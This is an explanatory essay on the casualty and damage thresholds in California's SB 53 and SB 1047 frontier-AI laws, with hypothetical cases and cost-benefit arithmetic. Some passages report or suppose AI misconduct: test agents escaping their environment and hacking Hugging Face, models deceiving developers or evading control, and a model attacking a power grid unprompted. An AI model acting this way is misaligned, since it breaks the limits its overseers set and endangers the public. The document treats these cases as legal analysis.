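# Severity thresholds in AI law: why the right figure depends on the duty it triggers

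## What a severity threshold does in an AI law

A severity threshold is the number of casualties or the amount of damage at which a law counts a harm as catastrophic. Three American states now have laws on frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems that take the most computing power to train. These laws deal with very large accidents and attacks and leave ordinary faults to other rules, so each uses a severity threshold to define which harms are large enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

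There is a good argument that we can't judge whether 50 is the right threshold without knowing what duty it triggers. Someone who calls 50 too low may be picturing a company that must pay ruinous damages, while someone who calls it too high may be picturing one that only has to write a safety plan. They don't yet disagree, because they are judging different duties. How far this argument goes depends on how a statute uses the figure.

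### The number and the clauses that use it

Severity thresholds usually sit among the definitions at the front of a law. In SB 53, the figure is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". The full text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Duties come from later clauses that use the defined term, such as the one requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Without such clauses, changing the figure would not change what anyone has to do.

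Because many clauses can use the same definition, an amendment to its number changes all of them, including clauses that nobody had in mind when they proposed it. SB 53 contains the definition twice, with the same figures, once for the duties of developers and once in the Labor Code to protect employees who report dangers.

### Planning, telling and paying

Three kinds of clause matter most here, and a restaurant is subject to all of them. The owner must write a fire evacuation plan, train the staff in it and keep it up to date. This is a planning duty, a duty to write, carry out and update a plan for managing a risk before harm occurs. The owner must also use the menu to warn customers about nuts and shellfish. This is a disclosure duty, a duty to tell the public or an authority about risks, tests or incidents. If a waiter leaves a puddle on the floor and a customer slips and breaks a wrist,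 a court may order the owner to pay for the treatment and the lost wages. This is liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm caused, which a court usually decides after the harm has occurred.

Unlike liability, a civil penalty is paid to the state for breaking a statute, whether or not anyone was harmed. The two are easy to confuse because the company pays either way. If an inspector finds a fire exit locked, for example, the city can fine the owner and keep the money even though there was no fire and no victim. Civil penalties are usually used to enforce planning and disclosure duties. Under SB 53, a developer whose models have never hurt anyone can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

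The distinction matters for the figure because damages grow with the size of the injury, while SB 53's penalty is capped however many people a model could have killed. Damages for a disaster that kills 60 people could be enormous.

### Risk above the figure and harm above the figure

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to harm above the threshold, so the threshold applies to harm that may never happen. A chemical plant with a tank that could poison 300 neighbours exceeds a 50-person threshold today, even if nobody has been hurt. If a valve then fails, but the wind carries the gas out to sea and only one worker dies, the plant still posed a risk to 300 people. Conversely, an accident that nobody could have foreseen can kill 60 people.

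If a law's threshold is based on actual harm, someone has to count the casualties, and people can settle disputes about what qualifies as a serious injury by looking at what happened. A threshold based on risk requires a forecast, and the outcome depends on the casualty figure and on what the developer judges to be "foreseeable" and "material", neither of which has a numerical definition. A strict or generous reading of "material" could easily affect the outcome more than raising the figure from 50 people to 100.

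SB 53 has a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that have already happened. Some of the incidents on its list require only one death or bodily injury, so the 50-person figure is not the statute's only severity threshold.

### Who must act, and what the duty covers

Suppose a city requires every hotel with more than 100 beds to write an emergency plan that covers any emergency that could injure more than ten guests. The 100-bed threshold is a trigger, a condition that brings a legal duty, penalty or power into effect. The ten-guest threshold limits what the duty covers. If the city lowers it to five, the plans must cover more emergencies, but no additional hotels have to write a plan.

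SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework works the same way. It applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The severity threshold only determines which dangers the framework has to address. If California cut the figure from 50 people to ten, the duty would cover no new companies, but those already covered would have more to assess and write about.

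In other laws, a severity figure can be part of the trigger itself. If a law forbids the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of killing more than 50 people, changing that number changes which models a company may release. This is a much larger consequence than adding some pages to a plan, though the edit to the definitions is the same.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the timeline in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The two houses passed the final text on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or other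 grave harm of comparable severity, through listed routes such as chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It put no number on "mass casualties", so a court would have had to interpret the phrase. The March 2024 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed also used the phrase without a number.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the means to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have required yearly outside audits and kept any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm off the market. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. It applied only to models above a certain computing power and training cost, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just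 as dangerous. He did not object in the message to the $500 million damage threshold or to the lack of a casualty number.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that were dropped, which include the shutdown capability, the requirements before training, the compulsory annual audits, and penalties that rose with the cost of computing. SB 53 mostly requires planning and disclosure. An earlier draft set the casualty figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the enacted law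 sets it at more than 50.

Summaries often get that figure slightly wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI bills, gives the American thresholds as 50 to 100 deaths. SB 53 counts death "or serious injury", so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody reaches the threshold. The statute does not define a serious injury. It does exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage, which matters for the billion-dollar part of the threshold because a stock market sell-off could wipe out that much in minutes.

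The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. If a model gave bad medical advice to thousands of people over a year, the harm would probably fall outside the definition, however many people were hurt.

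SB 53 has a laxer severity threshold than SB 1047 for financial damage, since the dollar figure doubled. No one can say whether it is laxer or stricter on casualties, because SB 1047 gave no casualty number.

### Negligence law has no minimum

Both bills would have added to negligence law, which is much older. Under negligence law, a person can sue whoever harmed them by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care "the default standard in common law", and SB 1047 used it for several of its own duties. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, the injury and the link between them. The injury does not have to be large or affect 50 people, so a single customer who breaks a wrist because of a restaurant's carelessness can sue.

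Severity still matters in a negligence case, but as a sliding scale with no minimum threshold. A sensible person takes more care over a danger that could kill than over one that could bruise, and a worse injury means a larger award.

SB 53 did not change any of this. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 1047 had the same provision. If a frontier model injures one person in California, that person can already try to sue the developer, regardless of the 50-person figure. The suit might fail, since it may be hard to prove which precaution the developer neglected. But an AI company can be answerable for harm that falls below the threshold.

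### The claim, and why it matters now

The claim at issue has two parts. The first is that nobody can judge a severity threshold without knowing which duty it triggers or limits. The second is that a low figure is easier to defend for safety plans and public reports than for liability or penalties. The first part could be right even if the second is wrong, and negligence law poses a problem for the second. Negligence is the most familiar form of liability, and it has no severity figure at all, which is odd if liability calls for a higher figure than planning does. A defender of the claim has to explain this, perhaps by showing that a special AI statute would add something to liability that negligence law lacks.

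The choice of figure is pressing because more legislators are using the same one. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 50 people and $1 billion, though *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

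The definition of catastrophic risk is much the same from state to state, but the duties attached to it differ. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped. A threshold that suited one set of duties now applies to others, and the states differ in whether anyone must review it. Under the New York State Senate's text, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services must report every year from January 2028 and include any updates to the act that it recommends, which could cover the severity threshold. SB 53 has no similar process for its threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not adjust its $1 billion figure for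 inflation, as SB 1047 would have done with its $500 million, so both numbers in SB 53's definition stay the same until the legislature votes to change them.

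## Tracing the figure through SB 1047 and SB 53

Anyone can find out what a bill's severity threshold does by finding the definition that contains the figure, then searching the text for the defined term and listing every clause that uses it. For each clause, they can note whether it requires harm that has already happened or only a risk of large harm, who can enforce it, and what a company can lose by breaking it.

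The search can miss clauses, because drafters often put one defined term inside another. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" to define a "critical safety incident", and its deadlines for incident reports mention only the incident. The penalty section also needs a full reading, because in SB 1047 the paragraph that sets the largest penalty does not contain the term "critical harm".

### What SB 1047 counted as critical harm

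The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) puts the definition in section 22602. Its $500 million figure applies only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to conduct by a model with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties count. Suppose someone used a model to help contaminate a port with radioactive material, and the clean-up cost $2 billion but nobody fell ill. The dollar figure would not apply, and the state would have to rely on a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity".

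Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no catch-all, so its threshold is more clearly defined. SB 1047 also counted the combined damage from a series of cyberattacks, while SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident.

Both definitions have exclusions. SB 1047 left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without the model, and harm done by other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. Because these exclusions are part of the definition, they narrowed only the clauses that used the term.

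### The duties in SB 1047 that used the term

SB 1047 required developers to write a protocol before training a model. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It also had to describe how the developer would test for that risk and when it would shut the model down. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, which made any promise in it binding.

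Before release, the developer again had a duty of reasonable care, this time in putting safeguards in place against critical harm. Section 22606 listed factors for a court to consider in deciding whether the developer had been careful enough, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risk. An earlier version of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzed the bill as it stood in June.

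The ban on release relied on the figure more heavily than any other clause did. A developer could not make a model available to the public, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill didn't say how probable the harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable, so a court would have had to decide. It might have accepted a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 people but not a one-in-a-hundred chance. The ban also didn't mention how careful the developer had been, which could matter after a disaster nobody foresaw.

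In the first months after SB 1047 was introduced, the same $500 million figure also helped determine which developers were exempt from some of its duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model was capable of enabling harm on the listed scale. This exempted it from many of the bill's safeguards, including the protocol and the shutdown capability, so lowering the figure would have brought more developers under those duties. In June the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final text has none, so the figure stayed at $500 million but no longer affected which developers needed a protocol.

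From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying with these duties. The figure would have affected the audits only through those duties. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General that included an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause.

Developers had to report incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A reportable incident was one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a critical failure of the developer's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

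A clause protecting employees who reported dangers also used the term. The duties to have a shutdown capability and reasonable cybersecurity did not, although the cybersecurity had to be appropriate to the model's risks.

### Section 22606 and the largest penalty

All of the duties above concern risk, but the clause that would have cost a developer the most applied mainly to harm that had already occurred. Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. The penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft, or amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

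That list set no minimum severity. One broken arm would have been enough if a violation of the bill caused it. Critical harm was not required, and without a violation it would not have led to the penalty.

The penalty ceiling rose with the cost of the model, regardless of how many people died. Apart from fine-tuned versions of existing models, SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. So for any covered model trained from scratch, the ceiling for a first violation would have been more than $10 million, over ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

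The rest of section 22606 had no injury requirement. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply and seek monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June bill allowed court orders and damages only after harm or an imminent threat. The summary lists the penalty separately, without repeating that condition, and bases it on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. By August the condition applied to the penalty instead, and the Attorney General could have sued over a violation that had hurt nobody.

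Two other groups faced smaller penalties that did not depend on injury. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to check their customers' identities and could owe up to $50,000 for a first failure. Auditors who broke the rules could also face penalties, capped at $10 million for related violations.

### The duties in SB 53 that use the term

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" mostly to define what a developer has to write about. A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, addresses that risk, uses outside evaluators, secures the weights of unreleased models and responds to incidents. The severity threshold determines which dangers the framework must cover, and the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities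 within that scope.

Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, none of which depends on the severity threshold. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. A model can be dangerous long before its public release, for instance if it gets around the controls on a company's own network.

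Incident reports go to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury caused by a breach of a model's weights or a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

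This wording mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal think tank, thought it "far from clear" whether the hack met the threshold. The state would have had a better case for demanding a report under SB 1047, because a model acting on its own was on the list and the incident only had to increase the risk of critical harm.

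SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A second ban prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The severity threshold limits which statements the first ban covers, so a false claim about a danger that could injure five people would usually fall outside it. The same claim could still break the second ban if the developer's framework covered that danger. The law also uses "catastrophic risk" to define which local rules it overrides.

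Under section 22757.15, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, or fails to report an incident or comply with its own framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation", but the section does not specify whether that includes the number of people hurt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the section sets no penalty if they don't.

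### The results in one table

| Clause | What the severity threshold does | Risk or actual harm? | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | | | | |
| Safety protocol | Sets which dangers the protocol must address | Risk | Attorney General | Court order, plus the largest penalty where it applies |
| Reasonable care | Sets which harms the developer must take care to prevent | Risk | Attorney General | Same as for the protocol |
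| Ban on release | Helps decide which models a company may release | Unreasonable risk | Attorney General | Same as for the protocol |
| Yearly audit | Applies only through the duties under audit | Neither | Attorney General | Same as for the protocol; separate penalties for auditors |
| 72-hour incident report | Helps decide which incidents count | An event that raised the risk | Attorney General | Same as for the protocol |
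| Largest penalty (section 22606) | Nothing | A violation that caused any death, injury, property harm or theft, or an imminent public threat | Attorney General | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| **SB 53** | | | | |
| Safety framework | Sets which dangers the framework must address | Risk | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report | Sets which risk assessments large developers must summarise | Risk | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
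| Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Sets which internal assessments to send | Risk | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident report | Helps define two of the four kinds of incident | Actual harm for three kinds, higher risk for one | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Ban on misleading statements | Limits the subject matter | Neither; the statement is enough | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
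| Penalty (section 22757.15) | Nothing | Neither; a listed failure is enough | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

The column for actual harm contains almost no large figures. In SB 1047, the only clause that required injury could apply to an injury of any size. In SB 53, harm above the threshold triggers one kind of incident report, and the penalty is for failing to send that report.

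### What the Attorney General would have to prove

Both bills leave enforcement of these duties to the Attorney General, but the work involved is very different. To win the largest penalty under SB 1047, the state would have had to prove a violation and either an injury it caused or an imminent threat. Proving the violation could have been hard, because lawyers would have argued over what a careful developer would have done, with expert witnesses comparing companies' protocols.

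Under SB 53, the main evidence is often a document the company itself published. If a company's framework promises a particular test before every release and the company skips it, the Attorney General has to prove that the company made the promise and skipped the test, but not that the test would have prevented anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

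This makes SB 53 easier to enforce against a company with a detailed framework than against one with a vague framework, because a promise to "take appropriate steps" is hard to break. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring each protocol to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each topic, and a court may have to decide how little detail is enough to comply.

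The Attorney General can also sue under laws that do not depend on SB 53's 50-person figure. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

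### Case 1: three deaths and $40 million in damage

The three cases below assume that training the model used $200 million of computing power and that the developer is large enough for every duty in SB 53 to apply. The SB 1047 results are hypothetical because the bill never became law.

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model on a poorly secured server, although its written plan requires much stronger protection. Thieves copy the weights and use the model to attack the computers of a regional hospital group. Three patients die, and the attack causes $40 million in damage.

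This is far below SB 1047's $500 million, and a court would be unlikely to call three deaths mass casualties. The largest penalty could still apply. The developer broke its duty to have reasonable cybersecurity and failed to carry out its protocol as written. If the Attorney General proved that either violation caused the deaths, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. A developer with an earlier violation could owe up to 30%, or $60 million. Section 22606 does not specify whether two failures behind the same accident would count as a first violation and a later one.

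The developer's lawyers would probably argue that the thieves caused the deaths, and much of the trial might be about that. The lawyers would gain little by pointing out that only three people died, because the penalty clause has no casualty figure.

The Attorney General could also seek damages, so the developer could lose more than $20 million. Under either bill, the families and the hospitals could also bring ordinary negligence suits relying on section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites.

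Under SB 53 itself, the developer could owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework. It would also have to report the theft within 15 days, because unauthorised access to the weights resulted in death. If it missed the deadline, it could owe up to $1 million more. The deaths create the duty to report, but they do not raise the cap on either penalty.

### Case 2: a developer ignores its framework and nobody gets hurt

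Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company is running late, so it releases a model without the test. Six months later, the experts test it and find that it offers no useful help.

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million because the company failed to comply with its own framework. If its transparency report claimed that the test had taken place, the false statement could bring a second penalty of up to $1 million. Proving that the model was harmless is not a defense, although a court might consider that in setting the amount.

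Skipping the test would also have violated SB 1047 if the developer had made the same promise in its protocol. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the test. But the penalty based on computing costs would not have applied, because the violation injured nobody, damaged nothing and posed no imminent threat, so the company would have owed no civil penalty. If the model had turned out to pose an imminent danger, the maximum penalty would have risen to $20 million even before anyone was hurt.

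So the milder law has the larger penalty here. This is easy to miss when comparing the bills' maximum penalties, but it could matter a great deal in practice because companies will probably skip steps far more often than they cause deaths.

The first public allegations under SB 53 look more like this case than like the hospital attack. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. If proved, either allegation could lead to penalties under SB 53 without evidence that a model hurt anyone, whereas SB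 1047's largest penalty would also have required an injury or an imminent threat.

### Case 3: sixty deaths despite reasonable care

Suppose a model launches a cyberattack on a power grid without any human telling it to, and 60 people die in the blackout. The developer had tested for this kind of behaviour, put sensible safeguards in place and followed its framework fully. The tests found nothing, and outside experts who later review them agree that a careful company would have released the model.

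The death toll is above SB 53's figure, and a court would very probably call it mass casualties under SB 1047. If severity alone determined liability, this developer would owe far more than the one in the hospital case.

Under SB 53, the developer owes no penalty if it reports the incident on time. It must report because people died after a loss of control. It may also have to report because a catastrophic risk came about, though it could dispute that by arguing the risk was not foreseeable. If 40 people had died instead of 60, the loss of control would still have made the incident reportable, and the penalty would still be zero.

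SB 1047 is less clear-cut. The developer took reasonable care, so it did not violate the clauses that required it. The Attorney General could still cite the ban on release, which applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm and did not mention care. If a court found that the model posed such a risk on the day of its release, the release was a violation, and the penalty could reach $20 million.

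This is as close as either bill comes to making a company pay because harm crossed the figure. But the court would have to judge the risk at the time of release, and 60 deaths do not prove that it was unreasonable, because a reasonable risk can still lead to deaths. Here the tests found nothing and independent experts would have released the model too, so the developer would have a strong defence. No cases have been decided under the bill, however, and a court might read the ban more strictly.

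A negligence suit would probably fail for the same reason, because the developer was not careless. The victims' families could try other claims under existing law, such as product liability, which does not always require proof of carelessness.

Crossing the severity threshold was not sufficient for liability under either bill, and the hospital case shows that it was not necessary under SB 1047 either. Whether a modest accident could bankrupt a company depended on other clauses, not on how low the figure was. Cutting SB 53's figure to ten people would leave the maximum penalty per violation unchanged in all three cases, although developers' frameworks would be longer and contain more commitments they could breach.

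## Weighing false triggers against missed ones

If a legislator sets a severity threshold too low, there will be false triggers, where a duty applies and does more harm than good. If the threshold is too high, there will be missed triggers, where a duty would have helped but doesn't apply. How much harm each mistake does depends on the duty, and simple arithmetic can show how large the difference is.

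### A break-even figure for each duty

Suppose a duty costs C for each AI model it covers. Without the duty, the model has a probability p of causing an incident that does s dollars of harm. If the duty would prevent a share r of that harm, the duty is worth having when p × r × s is greater than C. The break-even severity is therefore C/(p × r). A legislator who knew C, p and r could set the threshold there.

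Nobody knows them. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates for any real law. They all assume that p is 1%.

A duty to publish a risk report might cost the developer $0.5 million in staff time and prevent 5% of the harm, perhaps because an outside reader sometimes spots a danger that the company missed. The break-even severity would then be $0.5 million divided by 0.0005, or $1 billion. This matches SB 53's damage figure only because of the inputs used here. If the report cost $1 million, the break-even severity would be $2 billion.

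Suppose a ban on release prevents 90% of the harm, and the rest comes from models that are stolen or escape during testing. The ban costs $500 million in lost revenue and benefits to users. The break-even severity is $500 million divided by 0.009, or about $56 billion. The ban prevents 18 times as much harm as the report but costs 1,000 times as much, so its severity threshold should be about 56 times as high.

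Suppose the law sets the severity threshold far too low for both the report and the ban, so both apply to a model that could do only $200 million of harm. The report prevents $100,000 of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) and costs $500,000, so society loses $400,000. The ban prevents $1.8 million of expected harm and costs $500 million, so society loses about $498 million. The same mistake costs society more than a thousand times as much with the ban as with the report.

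A false trigger costs at most C, but the cost of a missed one has no such limit. For a model that could do $1 trillion of harm, the $500,000 report would prevent $500 million of expected harm. So a legislator who is unsure how bad an incident could be has good reason to set a low figure for a cheap duty. The same reasoning applies to a ban, except that each false trigger costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

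For some clauses, C is smaller than it looks. For example, lowering SB 53's threshold only adds dangers to a safety framework, so C is the cost of covering one more danger, which may be much less than the cost of the whole framework.

### Lawsuits cost little until someone is hurt

Liability needs a different formula because most of its costs arise only after harm. Suppose a lawsuit costs L in lawyers' fees, expert witnesses and court time. L excludes damages, because they only transfer money from the company to the victims. The expected cost per model is p × L, so liability is worth having when p × r × s is greater than p × L. The p cancels out, so the break-even severity is L/r.

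If L is $20 million and the threat of a suit prevents 20% of the harm, break-even is $100 million, a tenth of the figure for a report. It would be slightly lower if the threat works by preventing incidents, since fewer incidents mean fewer suits. Liability therefore calls for a lower figure than reports do in this example, contrary to the claim that it calls for a higher one. This also helps explain how negligence law can work without a minimum severity.

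But liability can also have costs before anyone is hurt. A company that fears suits may delay a useful model, pay for paperwork that makes nobody safer, or drop the project. Because this cost, K per model, arises whether or not an incident happens, the break-even severity becomes (K/p + L)/r. If K is $50 million, K/p is $5 billion, which is 250 times L, and break-even rises to about $25 billion.

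| Duty (invented inputs) | Break-even severity if p = 1% | Break-even severity if p = 0.1% | Value of p at which a $1 billion figure breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Release ban | About $56 billion | About $556 billion | About 56% |
| Liability, no fear of suits | $100 million | $100 million | Any; $1 billion is already above break-even |
| Liability, K = $50 million | About $25 billion | About $250 billion | About 28% |

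The claim about liability therefore depends on K. With the other inputs unchanged, the right figure for liability is higher than the one for the report if K exceeds $1.8 million per model, and higher than the one for the ban if K exceeds about $111 million.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) gives a respectable argument for why K might be large, based on the fact that courts make mistakes. In its example, a company is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant with a safe design that needs no extra precautions. If the plant has an accident anyway, a court may wrongly decide that the design was unsafe and hold the company liable. Some companies with safe designs will therefore not build.

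This is a loss to society only if the plant would have been worth building, and in their model the case for intervening also requires that the company capture less of the benefit than society gets. That may well be true of an AI model that speeds up medical research, but it is less obviously true of one whose main effect is to take customers from a competitor. If fear of lawsuits stops a company from releasing something that really is too dangerous, the lost release is a benefit and belongs under r, not K.

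### Shavell on lawsuits and safety rules

Scholars of law and economics have long studied the choice between suing after an accident and regulating before it, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that bear on the choice: whether companies or the state know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

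Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. AI developers probably do know more about their models than any state agency. Rules work well when victims can't afford lawyers, can't trace the harm to its source, or would be suing a company with no money. Tracing could be a serious problem with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that a company hit by malware may never learn that the attacker wrote it with an AI tool.

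The liability formula above is a rough version of an argument Shavell (2012) later made in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. He imagines a restaurant that can cut its risk of fire from 4% to 1% by installing sprinklers for $2,000. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm. Requiring them is therefore worthwhile only if enforcement costs less than $1,000.

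If inspectors visit every restaurant to check for sprinklers, the rule is worth having only if a visit costs less than $1,000. Under negligence law, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. The owner will install them, because going without means a 4% chance of paying $100,000. With sprinklers, the chance of a fire is only 1%, so checking is worthwhile even if it costs up to $100,000 per fire.

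Random inspections make regulation cheaper, but it still costs more than negligence law. With a $100,000 fine, the state needs to inspect only 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers the cheaper option, and inspections are then worthwhile if each costs no more than $50,000. Negligence law is still cheaper because an owner who skips the sprinklers is more likely to have a fire and end up in court, whereas a random inspection is just as likely to reach a careful owner as a careless one.

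Shavell uses this to explain why courts examine more details than regulators do. After a fire, a court may ask whether paper decorations were too close to a hot lamp, which a fire code might not mention. Similarly, a court could examine an odd decision about an AI model's safeguards that no statute had anticipated.

The break-even test is close to one that judges already use. In a 1947 case that Shavell quotes, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity. Hand's test covers one precaution by one defendant, but a legislator must apply it to a duty that binds every covered company.

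### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

All of this assumes that the company has enough money to pay. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm like one that does $30,000, because they lose everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm and spend too little on making it safe.

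The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the sprinkler example, an owner facing strict liability would install the system only if the restaurant had more than about $67,000 to lose. Under negligence, $50,000 is enough, because a careful owner avoids liability altogether. Both amounts are below the $100,000 of harm, so liability can affect a company's behaviour even if the company couldn't pay for the entire disaster. But the owner of a restaurant with $10,000 to lose would skip the sprinklers under either rule, since the expected loss is only $400. An inspector could still use a fine of a few thousand dollars to make that owner install them.

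The largest AI developers could easily cover damage equal to the figures in SB 1047 and SB 53. Drawing on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand. It could pay for a $1 billion incident many times over, though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so some of that money might not be available to victims. But SB 53's stricter duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a developer of that size might not survive a $1 billion judgment.

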